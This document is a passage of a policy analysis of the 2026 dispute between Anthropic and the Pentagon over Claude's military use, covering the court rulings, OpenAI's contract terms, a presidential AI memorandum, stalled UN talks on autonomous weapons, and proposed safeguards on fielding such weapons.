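With that offer, a company known for its safety research proposed to use such research to remove its own objection to autonomous weapons. Few examples show the first two links of the enabling claim more clearly. But the Pentagon did not accept, which counts against the third link, because a department that saw unreliability as its main obstacle would have had good reason to accept. However, this is only Amodei's account, and officials may have had other reasons, such as not wanting to depend more on a supplier they were arguing with.

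The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it did not want to use AI "to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", but that it would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026, *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*). Neither side said it wanted Claude to control such a weapon at that point, but they disagreed about who should have the power to rule out that use.

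The Pentagon had a reasonable argument. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. No commander would want to do that during an attack. Michael was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

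On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. In March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude from their systems.

### Two courts and two designations

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. The government appealed a week later, according to a court brief by Anthropic (2026). On 27 August Lin ruled that the measures were unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue in her court concerns sabotage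 by an adversary, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would commit any.

The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the company cannot reach a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but conceded that the technology itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose a different supplier. Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government was expected to appeal this ruling too.

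A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation, which rests on a broader 2018 law. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had grounds to worry that the company would redesign Claude to refuse some military work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

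According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the court's majority thought the law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic can't alter a model the Pentagon already has, but it decides how to train the next one, and the Pentagon will need newer models. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deceptive acts, not at a company that openly enforces the terms of its contract. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

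Amodei gave the unpredictability of AI as a reason to keep Claude out of weapons. At a hearing in May, two of the judges treated it as a reason for the Pentagon to distrust Anthropic, and one of them called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The majority's reasoning could affect safety research beyond this case. AI companies commonly train their models to refuse dangerous requests. If the Pentagon considers such a request lawful and necessary, it could argue that the training itself makes the company a supply-chain risk. The court did not go that far. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supports the Pentagon's position, argues instead in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vital supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when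 it reserves control over lawful military uses.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear it. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its contractors from using Claude in defence work.

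### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. According to the extracts that OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require an operator to approve each target, this clause adds little to the Pentagon's existing restrictions.

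OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the models. They run in data centres, not on the weapons. OpenAI also keeps its own safety filters and involves staff with security clearances. A drone that has lost its radio link can't reach a model in a data centre, so the arrangement rules out some autonomous weapons in practice. It would not stop a model from being used to choose targets for drones that still have a link. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival on the day his own company lost the Pentagon's business.

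The two companies' terms differ mainly in who can change the rule, and less in the uses they mention. Anthropic's limit would have stayed in force even if the Pentagon had relaxed its policy. OpenAI's limit depends on that policy, although OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the standards in force when they signed it. If that is right, relaxing Directive 3000.09 would not loosen the contract unless the two sides renegotiated it.

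### What the June memorandum adds

In his June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, President Trump made it harder for suppliers to impose limits like Anthropic's. In the published text, he tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

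Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This extends to subcontractors. An agency can make an exception for up to a year if national security requires it, but must report it to the White House within 30 days. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many see this clause as a response to the dispute with Anthropic. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, predicts that agencies will turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements.

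An army has good reason not to buy a weapon that its supplier can switch off in wartime. But the rule could delay a repair. Suppose the maker of a target-recognition program discovers that the version in service mistakes ambulances for troop carriers. The company could warn the Pentagon at once, but it would have to wait for approval before disabling the program or sending a correction. The wait might be an hour or a month, depending on how many officials have the skills to check the correction.

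Harsh treatment of one supplier may also make others less candid. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail. In the California case, Anthropic gave evidence that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Another company that knows its model is unreliable now has a strong reason to say so quietly, or not at all. If it stays silent, officials would lose safety evidence that only the developer has.

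### When reliability improves

A limit based on unreliability weakens as the technology improves. Suppose a contract bars a model from choosing targets until it makes fewer mistakes than trained soldiers, who choose wrongly in 1% of attacks. The model starts at 10%. If its error rate halves every year, it falls below the soldiers' rate after four years, reaching about 0.6%. If safety researchers find a way to halve the rate every six months, the limit lapses after two years. Safety research would then make the weapon permissible two years earlier, provided that only the contract was holding it back.

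Amodei's statement gives no such figure, so Anthropic and the Pentagon could disagree about whether the same test results showed that the model had become reliable enough. Anthropic would be under commercial pressure to say they did, especially with several competitors ready to supply the Pentagon.

Amodei also objected that fully autonomous weapons can't be relied on to show the judgment that professional troops do, and that they need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". Engineers and officials could build some of those guardrails. He wrote too that such weapons may prove critical to national defence, so he was objecting only to using them now.

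His main objection to mass surveillance, by contrast, gets stronger as AI improves. He argues that powerful AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A more reliable model would do this better. Someone who wants a lasting limit on autonomous weapons needs an argument more like this one, for example that a person should make any decision to kill.

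### Rules on the weapon

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. Endorsing states undertake, among other things, to test military AI for its intended uses, to have senior officials oversee the applications with the gravest consequences, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration applies inside armed forces, where grant conditions and journal reviewers have no power. However, it is not legally binding, it does not ban any weapon, and each government judges its own compliance. A state that wanted to field an autonomous weapon could meet most of the commitments with good engineering, so the declaration gives armed forces another use for safety research.

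Many governments want a binding treaty. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026. Before the convention's review conference that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations.

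The conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate binding rules. The countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners complained of two more years of delay. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from the United States and Russia. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them, including the countries that most want autonomous weapons, can block restrictions unless the others negotiate a treaty elsewhere without it.

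A treaty would also be hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone whose operator approves each target may look identical to one that chooses its own, because the difference is in the software. Inspectors would need access to the program or to records of past attacks, and few armed forces would willingly show either to a rival.

In a 2025 paper on military AI, Simmons-Edler and colleagues try to make rules more precise by basing them on how the technology behaves. They focus on weapons that use modern AI for targeting or battlefield decisions, which they argue carry risks that older autonomous weapons don't, such as unexpected escalation and poor reliability in unfamiliar environments. They want AI researchers involved at every stage, from writing the rules to applying them. Such a rule could require new tests before an army uses a weapon in a new climate. It would not apply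 to an older missile-defence gun or to the published mathematics.

The approach depends on keeping the technical details up to date, which a treaty that takes 14 years to discuss can't do. National regulators could revise them faster, and a treaty could set the few prohibitions that don't depend on the state of the technology.

### Guarding the decision to field

Three measures would let safety researchers keep publishing while making it harder for a government to field a weapon just because one objection to it no longer applies. The Pentagon could adopt parts of these measures itself, but they would last longer if they were written into law.

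The Pentagon's operational test office judges weapons but does not decide whether to field them, and in 2025 the defence secretary cut its staff sharply. Congress could forbid the Pentagon to field an autonomous weapon until an independent tester has passed it, and protect the tester's budget. In an emergency, the defence secretary could overrule a refusal in writing and notify Congress, much as the law already requires for a waiver of Directive 3000.09. Weapons developers would then have a greater need for good safety techniques, so this measure could strengthen the claim that safety research enables fielding. Researchers who devise tests that expose failures would also gain a buyer, because the Pentagon currently has little incentive to pay for such tests.

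Nobody outside the government can tell whether the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons has ever stopped one. Each year the Pentagon could publish how many weapons entered the review and how many were approved, refused, exempted by waiver or withdrawn by their developers. Withdrawals matter because a strict review may work mostly by persuading developers to change their plans, as may have happened with American reviews of virus research. If ten weapons entered and seven were withdrawn, the review would evidently be having an effect. If all ten passed within a month, either the weapons were excellent or the review was a formality. An enemy would learn very little from these totals, although the Pentagon might have to combine several years if one year had only a single case.

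Some limits on autonomous weapons would still apply to a machine that never made a mistake. Examples are the commitment by Presidents Biden and Xi to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Red Cross's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons against people. A limit based on Anthropic's reliability argument would not apply to such a machine. Limits that apply regardless of reliability have a drawback, since a machine that errs less than a soldier might have spared some civilians, and a legislature is a better place to weigh that than a contract negotiation. If Congress adopted one, a university could publish a better geofence without removing the last barrier to machines that choose people to kill, because that barrier would not depend on how well the machine works.
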